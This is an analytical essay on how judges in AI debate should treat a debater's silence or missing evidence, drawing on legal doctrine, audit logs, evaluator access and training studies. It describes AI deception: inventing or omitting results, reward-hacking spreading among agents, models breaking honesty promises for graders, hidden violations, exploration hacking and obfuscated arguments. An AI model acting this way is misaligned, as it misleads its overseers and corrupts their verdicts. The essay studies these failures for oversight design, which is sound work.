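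A developer that controls the whole log could alter entry 500 and recompute all the later codes in moments, so it has to give the latest code to an outside custodian at regular intervals, perhaps every ten minutes. It can then rewrite only what it has logged since the last deposit. The custodian doesn't need to see the log, and in practice the code doesn't reveal the entries.

A related method lets the developer prove that a single entry is genuine without disclosing the rest. The software computes a code for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those codes, and so on until one code remains, which it gives to the custodian. In a log with about a million entries, the developer can show the judge the 4:00 entry and 20 codes, and the judge can use them to recompute the final code. This would help a company that wants to keep its other research private.

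The 4:00 entry can also include a code computed from the results file. If the agent later produces a file, the judge can use the code to check whether it is the original or a more favorable replacement. But if the file contained only the word "better" or "worse", anyone could compute the code for each word and see which one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the code and keeping the string secret until the file has to be produced.

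None of these methods detects an entry that was false when it was written or an event that the software never recorded. If the agent ran the second comparison on an instrument that wasn't connected to the log, the chain would be intact but the run would be missing from it.

### When someone had a duty to record

A duty to log makes a missing entry more useful as evidence. Suppose the laboratory's rules require an entry for every run and the instrument numbers its runs automatically. If the log contains runs 41 and 43 but not 42, the opponent can prove that run 42 took place and that someone failed to record it or removed the entry. The nurse's blank comments in *Hamilton* were much weaker evidence because no independent count showed that she had ever written any.

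The missing log entry still doesn't show what happened in run 42. The judge can hold the developer responsible for breaking the rule, and may then consider whether the circumstances also support an inference about the result. That inference is much stronger if the entry disappeared after the opponent asked for it than if the logging software had failed all night.

The same duty can protect an honest agent that never ran a second comparison. If the instrument cannot start a run until the log has an entry for it, and the log contains only one comparison, the agent has good evidence that there was no other run on that instrument.

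Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. These include events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, and events needed to monitor how it works in use. Companies will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, lists record-keeping among the postponed duties.

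The Act wouldn't solve the catalyst problem even if it applied today. An agent that tests catalysts would probably not count as a high-risk system, since those are systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to save every tool call or results file. A developer that wants to use logs in AI debate will have to set a stricter rule for itself.

### What happens when a company won't disclose its records

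The EU has a separate rule, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), for companies that fail to produce evidence after someone is harmed. The directive covers defective products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, property damage, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes.

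Suppose a company sells home heaters containing the new catalyst, and one of them poisons its owner with carbon monoxide. Under Article 9, the owner must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the agent's log. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

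If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the heater is defective. The company can rebut the presumption, for example with independent tests. The owner must still prove the injury. Usually the owner must also prove that the defect caused it, but the court will presume that link if the injury is typical of the defect.

This is easier for the owner than New York's test, because the owner must show that the claim is plausible, not that a particular document exists. But the disclosure rule seems to cover only evidence that exists, since a log the company never made is hardly at its disposal. The presumption is also about the heater and doesn't require the court to decide what the missing log contained.

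The directive will apply about a year before the first of the AI Act's logging duties. During that time, a company that keeps fewer records may have less to disclose. It won't necessarily escape liability, because Article 10 also lets claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving a defect, particularly when the technology is complex, show only that a defect is likely. Once the logging duties apply, failing to build a log into a high-risk system might lead a court to presume a defect, since Article 10 also covers products that break mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm.

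## Copies, opponents and outside examiners as witnesses

When a log is missing or a company won't release it, the judge needs a witness who can say what it contained. Courts often get this from a third party, such as Sprint in *Barrette*, which contradicted the defendant's story about his phone. For an AI debater, possible witnesses include exact copies of it and an opponent with the same memory. But a witness that knows everything the debater knows will usually share its mistakes, and perhaps its reasons for keeping quiet.

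### An opponent with the same weights

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, in which one model argues both sides. Barnes and colleagues relied on self-play in the theory behind their own debate rules. Because the debaters are copies, "they know everything the other knows", and an honest debater can predict how its opponent would answer a question.

This is close to literally true of the remembered retraction. If the opponent can give the journal, date and reason from memory, the agent's weights contain the same information, because both debaters run on the same weights. Human litigants cannot find out what an adversary remembers by consulting their own memories.

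The judge would still have to check that both debaters have the same weights, because the developer may have trained one of them further. Comparing digital fingerprints of the weights would reveal this. The judge also needs a log of the opponent's inputs, because the opponent may have read the notice during the debate instead of remembering it. The opponent might also invent a retraction to win, but anyone can look up the journal's notices.

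Even then, the opponent has proved only that the agent holds the evidence, and the agent may still not have recalled it. The opponent was looking for faults in the comparison method, which could easily bring a retraction to mind, whereas the agent was writing up a result. The opponent may also have reasoned for longer, and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled many more facts with reasoning than without.

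The opponent can't testify about the unreported run, because the result was never in its context window. An identical opponent could at most offer evidence of habit, for instance that it would normally repeat a comparison this important. That might help the judge estimate q, the probability that the agent holds a second result, but it can't show that the agent repeated the comparison on the night in question.

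If the debaters are different models, the opponent's memory is weaker evidence even about the retraction. A stronger opponent may have learned of retractions that the agent never did, and a weaker one may have missed some that the agent learned about. Like a count of training documents, the opponent's recall shows that a model could have learned the fact, but not that the agent did.

### Cross-examining a copy

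Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination in 2019 to deal with ambiguity. Their debaters had only 250 characters for each argument, too few to define every term, and dishonest debaters exploited this. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't necessarily make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but no such increase occurs. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was attacked.

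Cross-examination makes switching harder:

1. The opponent picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters.
2. The system creates a copy of the debater as it was just after writing that text, so the copy doesn't know what has happened since.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters.
4. The opponent may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.
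5. The question and answer go into the debate in place of an argument.

A copy of the debater that is asked what "the iceberg" means can't tell which meaning will suit the debater's argument later. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If they don't, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, questioning copies extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is believed to be larger. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples, but thought an evasive debater might still get around it.

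The method catches a debater that changes its story, but not one with a settled policy of saying "I know of no contrary run", because its copies will all say the same. Barnes and colleagues had a related worry. Their rules reward a debater for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the copy on the other side, and they suspected that this game has no stable solution. Coordinating on a flat denial is easy, though, because every copy only has to deny the run.

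Open questions would work better. An investigator could ask ten copies separately what the laboratory's instrument was doing between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. Copies that have to invent an explanation may contradict each other, as human accomplices do under separate questioning. But copies of one model are more likely than two people to invent the same explanation, so agreement between them is weak evidence of honesty.

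The judge should also see all ten answers. Suppose a copy of an honest agent gives a garbled answer that sounds incriminating 5% of the time. An opponent with ten attempts then has a 40% chance of getting at least one.

### What a copy can testify about

A copy of the agent with its context from 4:05 a.m., just after it opened the results file, could describe the result. It would have less reason to hide anything, because it would not yet have written the report or heard the opponent's charge. But the developer can create this copy only from saved text of the agent's context window, and an investigator who has that text can read the result directly. The copy is mainly useful when that text is very long, because it can point to the passage that matters.

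A copy without that context has no information about the run, but it is a good witness to the retraction because it has the same weights as the accused agent and no stake in the debate. If it names the retraction when asked, the agent possessed the information and probably controlled it.

A denial from a fresh copy is much weaker evidence. Cywiński and colleagues built secret-keeping models that learned in training to deny their secrets, so a new copy of one would give the same denial. If the retraction is merely hard to recall, every copy will have the same difficulty.

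Ten copies that agree are also not equivalent to ten witnesses. If the model's training data linked the paper to another laboratory's scandal, all ten might report a retraction that never happened. The judge could catch that mistake by looking for a public retraction notice, but has no such check when the copies describe the agent's habits.

### Do models cover for one another?

Copies with identical weights can behave very differently depending on what they have just read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing code their instructions forbade. Teams of agents shared a record of each other's submissions. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

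The habit depended partly on the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An investigator should therefore start a witness with a clean context, without the transcript in which the accused agent's denials have gone unpunished.

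Copying a cheat is different from lying to protect a teammate, and there is little direct evidence about such lying. The nearest result in Vaid's experiments is encouraging. An AI reviewer that read the agents' code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer could see the code and lost nothing by rejecting a cheat. A copy in a debate would have to volunteer something that only it and the accused agent knew, and it might share the accused agent's learned desire to win.

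Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in these tests. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although it was reporting a problem with the task, not with a teammate. Vaid cautions that model rankings may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer who wants an independent AI witness could have a different model read the logs, but that model couldn't provide evidence about what the agent's weights contain.

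### Asking the debater to confess

The accused agent might tell the truth itself if it weren't penalized for doing so. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess, on request, to any violation of its instructions in its latest response. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the confession is a separate output that is rewarded in training only for honesty. Admitting to cheating raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the main answer.

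In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all tests on average. The share of violations it hid would be about 9% if it broke its instructions in half of the tests, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them. In some tests of hacking, it confessed to nearly 90% of violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

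VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that most missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions rather than deception. A model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognize, which is another reason to ask about specific actions, such as whether the agent ran the comparison more than once.

False confessions matter just as much to a judge. OpenAI counts them separately, as cases where the model follows its instructions but confesses anyway, and the 4.4% figure doesn't include them. If confessions had the same error rates as the possession test in the earlier example, and one agent in ten were hiding a run, a third of confessions would be false, though a failure to confess would be strong evidence that the agent wasn't hiding a run.

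Ordinary chatbots may confess falsely much more often. When users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denied, one of them pointed out that the model admitted its mistakes when challenged. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, replied that this proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologize even when they made the right choice. An investigator should treat a confession as a lead. If the agent says it repeated the comparison at 2 a.m. and names the file, the investigator can look for the file.

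Debate can also make confessing unsafe for the agent. A judge who reads "I left out a bad run" will probably rule against the agent. If the developer then trains the agent on that verdict, the agent will lose reward for confessing. The developer could avoid this by showing confessions to judges only in debates that it never uses for training.

### Examiners inside AI companies

A human examiner inside the developer could read the agent's logs and files and question copies of it in private. Until recently, developers tightly controlled such work. METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

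According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in the autumn. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that Anthropic set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

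METR's first report under this kind of arrangement estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

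A table like this is close to proof of possession, because an outsider confirms that the evidence exists and that the company has it. HCC never had evidence this strong. An adverse inference would still be hard to justify, because arbitrators don't draw one when a party has a satisfactory explanation, and Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

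A court could resolve the matter by reading the evidence in private. In November 2026, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a December 4 letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

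OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their staff can, depending on the task, use saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to OpenAI's researchers. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the critic Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

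thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such a refusal could tell a judge more than ordinary silence, because Apollo would already have heard about the item from someone inside the company.

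### How these examiners differ from a court's

In *HCC v. Flowers*, both sides chose the forensic examiner, who searched named devices for one company's data after a court order. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* points out that AI companies choose their own examiners. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual members of the examiner's team. Even an examiner the company doesn't pay may worry about losing access if it reports unwelcome findings.

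The examiners at AI companies also have a much broader job than a debate would require. Apollo, for example, will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo must look for any sign of misconduct across a great deal of activity, and finding none would leave room for doubt. A debate judge could ask an examiner only whether the agent's folder contains a second set of results and whether they contradict the agent's claim. The opponent and the developer could choose the examiner together, and the judge could fix the question's wording in advance. The answer would reveal almost nothing about how the developer builds its models, so the developer would have little reason to redact it.

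A narrow request would also give the examiner less to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If an examiner tells a debate judge that no second run exists, the judge should ask whether a person or an AI agent searched the folder.

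## What debaters learn when judges infer without proof

When developers train debaters on a judge's verdicts, the behavior that won becomes more likely. A judge who draws adverse inferences without proof that a debater has the evidence will therefore get some debates wrong and also change how debaters behave in later ones.

Debaters would probably learn to stop admitting ignorance, because admitting it loses debates, and to accuse opponents of hiding evidence, because accusations carry no penalty. They would probably also invent evidence when they have none, and they might avoid looking for evidence that could hurt them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained debaters under different rules about silence and compared the results. Support for these predictions comes from related settings, and it is much stronger for bluffing and accusations than for avoidance.

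### When inventing a result pays

Suppose the opponent accuses the catalyst agent of not reporting a run, and the outcome of the debate depends entirely on that accusation. (The numbers here are illustrative.) The judge rules against silent agents 60% of the time, whether or not they have anything to hide. An agent can instead invent a second run that went well. The judge catches the lie 40% of the time and rules against the agent, but otherwise believes it.

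An agent that never ran a second comparison wins 40% of its debates when it stays silent and 60% when it invents a result, so training on these verdicts would teach it to invent results.

Suppose the judge penalises silence only after proof that the agent holds a contrary run. The test for this detects 90% of agents that hold one and wrongly flags 5% of those with no second run. The table shows how often each agent wins.

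| What happens | Agent with no second run | Agent hiding a contrary run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent, judge infers without proof | 40% | 40% |
| Agent stays silent, judge requires proof | 95% | 10% |
| Agent invents a good run | 60% | 60% |

An honest agent with nothing to report now does much better by staying silent. The test doesn't have to be very accurate, because staying silent is better than inventing something as long as the false-alarm rate is below 40%, the rate at which the judge catches inventions here.

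Proof of possession doesn't remove every reason to lie, because the agent with a contrary run still does best by inventing a good one. Storing a digital fingerprint of the real results file in the log would help by exposing an invented file. The developer could also penalize a detected invention more than an ordinary loss. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a detected invention −P, inventing is worth 0.6 − 0.4P on average. Under the rule that requires proof, silence is worth 0.1 to that agent, so P would have to exceed 1.25 for silence to be better.

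### Evidence that scoring can teach models to bluff

Many tests of language models already penalise honest ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

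Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Unlike a student who guesses and may be right, a debater who invents a run can succeed only if the judge believes it. Whether it bluffs depends on what the judge can detect, so stating a confidence threshold wouldn't help unless the judge could also catch invented runs.

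Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a survey of tests. In an experiment reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then gave them problems with essential information missing. The training cut the rate at which models said "I don't know" by more than 80% in some cases. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it on 2% of one set of unanswerable problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward, that figure was 90%.

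The same model did worse on one set of competition problems, with 50% accuracy instead of 57%, though its accuracy on another set didn't change. The smallest model hardly learned to admit ignorance. Still, a developer could try something similar in debate by including cases where the developer knows that a debater has no further evidence, and rewarding the debater for telling the judge so.

AI judges may also penalize uncertainty without being instructed to. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that AI judges were biased against hedged answers. Human judges showed almost no such bias, with accuracy of 87.0% on hedged answers and 87.3% on plain ones. The AI judges in that study are old, so newer ones may be less biased.

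A debater could learn to bluff because bluffing happened to win, or because it worked out what the judge rewards. Bluffing learned the second way would spread more easily to new situations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

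The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

In a debate, a model like the late version would probably invent runs for a judge who punished silence, but it might readily admit ignorance to a judge who rewarded the admission. But its honesty would depend on expecting a reward, and could disappear in debates where it knew the judge couldn't check.

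Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues tested debate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come a little closer, because their models competed for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and were trained on simulated readers' choices between pairs of messages. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, despite instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%, while false claims in its posts rose from 1.7% to between 4% and 5%. The other model's posts became more accurate. Competing for approval therefore seems to encourage some invention, but these results don't suggest that it quickly makes a model lie habitually.

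### Accusations that cost nothing

In the example, an opponent who alleges a hidden run beats a silent agent 60% of the time, whether or not the agent hid one. The opponent therefore has no reason to check before making the allegation.

The best evidence comes from debaters trained on a judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Google model both solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, while a weaker model judged. The critic received a higher reward when more of the judge's votes went against the solution, even if the solution was right. In early experiments, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critiques kept growing and the critic was soon winning on almost all problems.

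A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Debate then worked better than training against the judge alone, reaching a peak accuracy of 74.7% compared with 72.6% and holding it for much longer. Kenton and colleagues still think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

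A word limit wouldn't stop a debater from accusing its opponent of hiding a run, because the accusation takes only one sentence. The judge also has less information than in a mathematical dispute, where the disputed step is written down.

It isn't clear how much a chance to reply would help the accused. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that most of the benefit of debate on code and logic problems came from the critic's opening statement, and that rebuttals made the verdict neither better nor worse. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge.

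Deducting points for each accusation can also restrain accusations. The debate rules that Barnes and Christiano's team developed already deduct a small part of a debater's score when it chooses which part of an argument to pursue next. Suppose an opponent loses 0.2 points for making an accusation and gains 1 point if the judge upholds it. If a judge who infers without proof upholds 60% of accusations, whether the agent is innocent or guilty, accusing always raises the opponent's expected score. If a judge who requires proof upholds 5% of accusations against innocent agents and 90% against guilty ones, accusing raises the expected score only when there is at least an 18% chance that the agent is guilty. The opponent then has a reason to investigate first.

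### Reasons not to look

Requiring proof of possession gives an agent more reason to avoid gathering evidence. Suppose it has run one comparison and thinks a second has a 30% chance of going badly. If it skips the second, a judge who requires proof will rule against it only after a false alarm, so it wins 95% of the time. If it runs the second, it has a 70% chance of getting a good result, which it discloses to win. If the result is bad, it hides it and escapes detection a tenth of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 73%.

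A judge who draws conclusions from silence without proof that the agent holds evidence gives the agent the opposite incentive, which is to run the experiment. The agent wins 82% of debates when it runs the experiment and only 40% when it skips it, because it needs a good result to show. An unfair rule about silence can therefore encourage useful experiments, although here it also encourages the agent to make up results.

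Nobody appears to have tested whether debaters learn to avoid evidence in this way. Escudé's disclosure model predicts something similar, but it is economic theory. The nearest idea in AI safety is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. That debater gives up reward to protect some other goal, whereas an agent that skips a second comparison is doing what the verdicts reward. Ordinary training could therefore produce such an agent without any hidden goal.

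The judge can respond by asking whether the agent did enough testing. A claim that rests on one comparison, when a second would have been easy to run, deserves less confidence than a claim that rests on several. The judge can mark the agent down for this without assuming what the second comparison would have shown.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

An honest debater can also fall silent because it can't find the mistake in an argument it knows is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that their debate rules couldn't deal with such arguments, which they called obfuscated.

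A debater can use a simple method to defend a false claim F with an argument whose error is hard to locate. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to reject. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four statements with one error among them, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024, each with only about a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one.

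Under the usual rules, a debater who can't identify the flaw loses, even though it is silent only because it doesn't have the information the judge is asking for. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments either, since honest answers to hard questions often need them. Barnes and Christiano's team thought it could build obfuscated arguments for every physics problem it was then studying.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes debate so that the opponent never has to point to the error. One debater, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one small enough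 for a person to judge.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover does the same thing within that claim, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator wins by stating its uncertainty accurately, which a judge who punishes silence would discourage.

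This restricts honest provers to stable arguments, in which small doubts about the individual claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem in July 2026. In the corrected version, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could defeat it, and an honest prover with no more stable argument loses.

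The method doesn't solve the problem of the unreported run, because it relies on a person settling the last small claim correctly, and nobody can tell from a debate whether a second run took place. An estimator could put the chance of an unreported run at 30% or 3%, and without a log, nothing later in the debate would show which estimate was better.

### How AI judges handle missing information

Training takes so many debates that an AI model would have to judge most of them. Debate may help such judges less than it helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate about an unfamiliar scientific topic raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could have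 been due to chance.

AI models also have trouble noticing that something is missing. In *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), 14 models compared an original document with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and listed what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on a score that penalises both missed items and wrong ones. Three models scored nearly 99.5% on a reversed test, in which they identified lines added to poems. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where text is absent.

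Those models date from early 2025, but the weakness has lasted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. They compared each judge's score for a flawed note with its score for a correct version, so guessing would pick out the flawed one half the time. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs picked it out 79–94% of the time. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50–63% of the time. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes didn't make the judges usable.

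Judges did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better version of this method caught 37% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues run a commercial judge themselves. Most of the judges in their study had no time to reason, so the best current models might do better. Still, the method follows the same logic as proof of possession, which is to establish what exists and then check whether it is there. A debate judge could do this with a list of every run on the laboratory's instrument, but a judge who reads only the debate has no such list.

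A judge with partial access to the evidence can make more mistakes than one with none. In one small experiment, two Llama models debated questions about fictional countries, and a judge that hadn't read the descriptions could ask a fact-checking model whether particular statements had support in the text. The larger of two judges ruled for the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates when it could ask no questions, 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It made no mistakes with twenty questions, but that setting had only 39 debates. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

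Two kinds of mistake explain most of this. Sometimes the judge checked something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had written, and the fact-checker rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered that the text didn't address this. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave that debater credit for the whole argument. The larger judge made more mistakes of the first kind, and the smaller judge made more of the second.

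The fact-checker's "no" was an adverse inference from what a document left out. A judge could easily make the same mistake with an incomplete log. If the log has no entry for a second run, the judge might take that as proof that the run never happened or that the agent erased the entry.

### Ignoring silence rewards omission

Debaters would learn to leave out unfavourable results if a judge never counted silence against anyone, even though this policy would avoid all of the errors above. Suppose the new catalyst is no better than the old one, so that each comparison favours it half the time by chance. An agent that runs five comparisons has a 97% chance of getting at least one good result. If it reports only one good result, and the judge ignores the other four comparisons even when a log proves they took place, the agent will nearly always win with a false claim.

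Learning to leave out facts would be at least as harmful as learning to invent them, and harder to spot, because every sentence in the agent's report would be true. Omissions can be common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which missing information made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. If a developer trained a note-writing model on scores from judges like theirs, the model would lose almost no reward for leaving out a fact.

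Requiring proof that an agent holds evidence produces a milder version of the same error. Agents will get away with omissions when nobody can prove they held the evidence, and these will include agents that thoroughly erase their records. Whoever sets the standard of proof has to decide how many such agents to tolerate in order to protect agents that have nothing to disclose.

### Weaker responses to silence

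When a judge suspects that an agent is withholding evidence but can't prove the agent has it, the judge has options between ruling against the agent and ignoring its silence.

| Response | Cost to an honest agent with nothing to disclose | Cost to an agent hiding a contrary run |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in the claim | Small if the judge thinks possession unlikely, large otherwise | The same |
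| Require a recorded search | Time and computing power | It must disclose the run, falsify the record or risk leaving a trace |
| Decline to decide | It loses a verdict it deserved | It avoids a defeat, but nobody accepts its claim |

Lowering confidence works best if the agent's reward is the judge's confidence in its claim, instead of all or nothing. Suppose the judge is 80% confident before considering the silence, and a second run would settle the matter. Using the ratio 1/(1 − qd) with d = 1, the judge's confidence should drop to 78% if the judge sees a 10% chance that the agent holds a second result. An agent that invented a run could expect a reward of at most 60%, because the judge catches 40% of inventions, so an honest agent still does better by staying silent. But if the judge sees a 90% chance that the agent holds the result, confidence falls to 29% and inventing a run is again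 the better choice. Adjusting confidence therefore protects honest agents only if the judge can sensibly estimate the chance that the agent holds the result, and it lowers the guilty agent's reward no more than the innocent one's.

A recorded search works much better for the results file than for the remembered retraction. The judge orders the agent to list every job on the instrument that night and open each results file, while separate software records what it does. An honest agent spends some time and gets a record of its search. A dishonest one has to disclose the file or visibly skip it. If the agent has run only one comparison, the judge can require a second, so the agent gains nothing by not looking. For the retraction, the agent can write pages of reasoning about whether it recalls any problem with the paper, but the record won't show whether it tried to remember.

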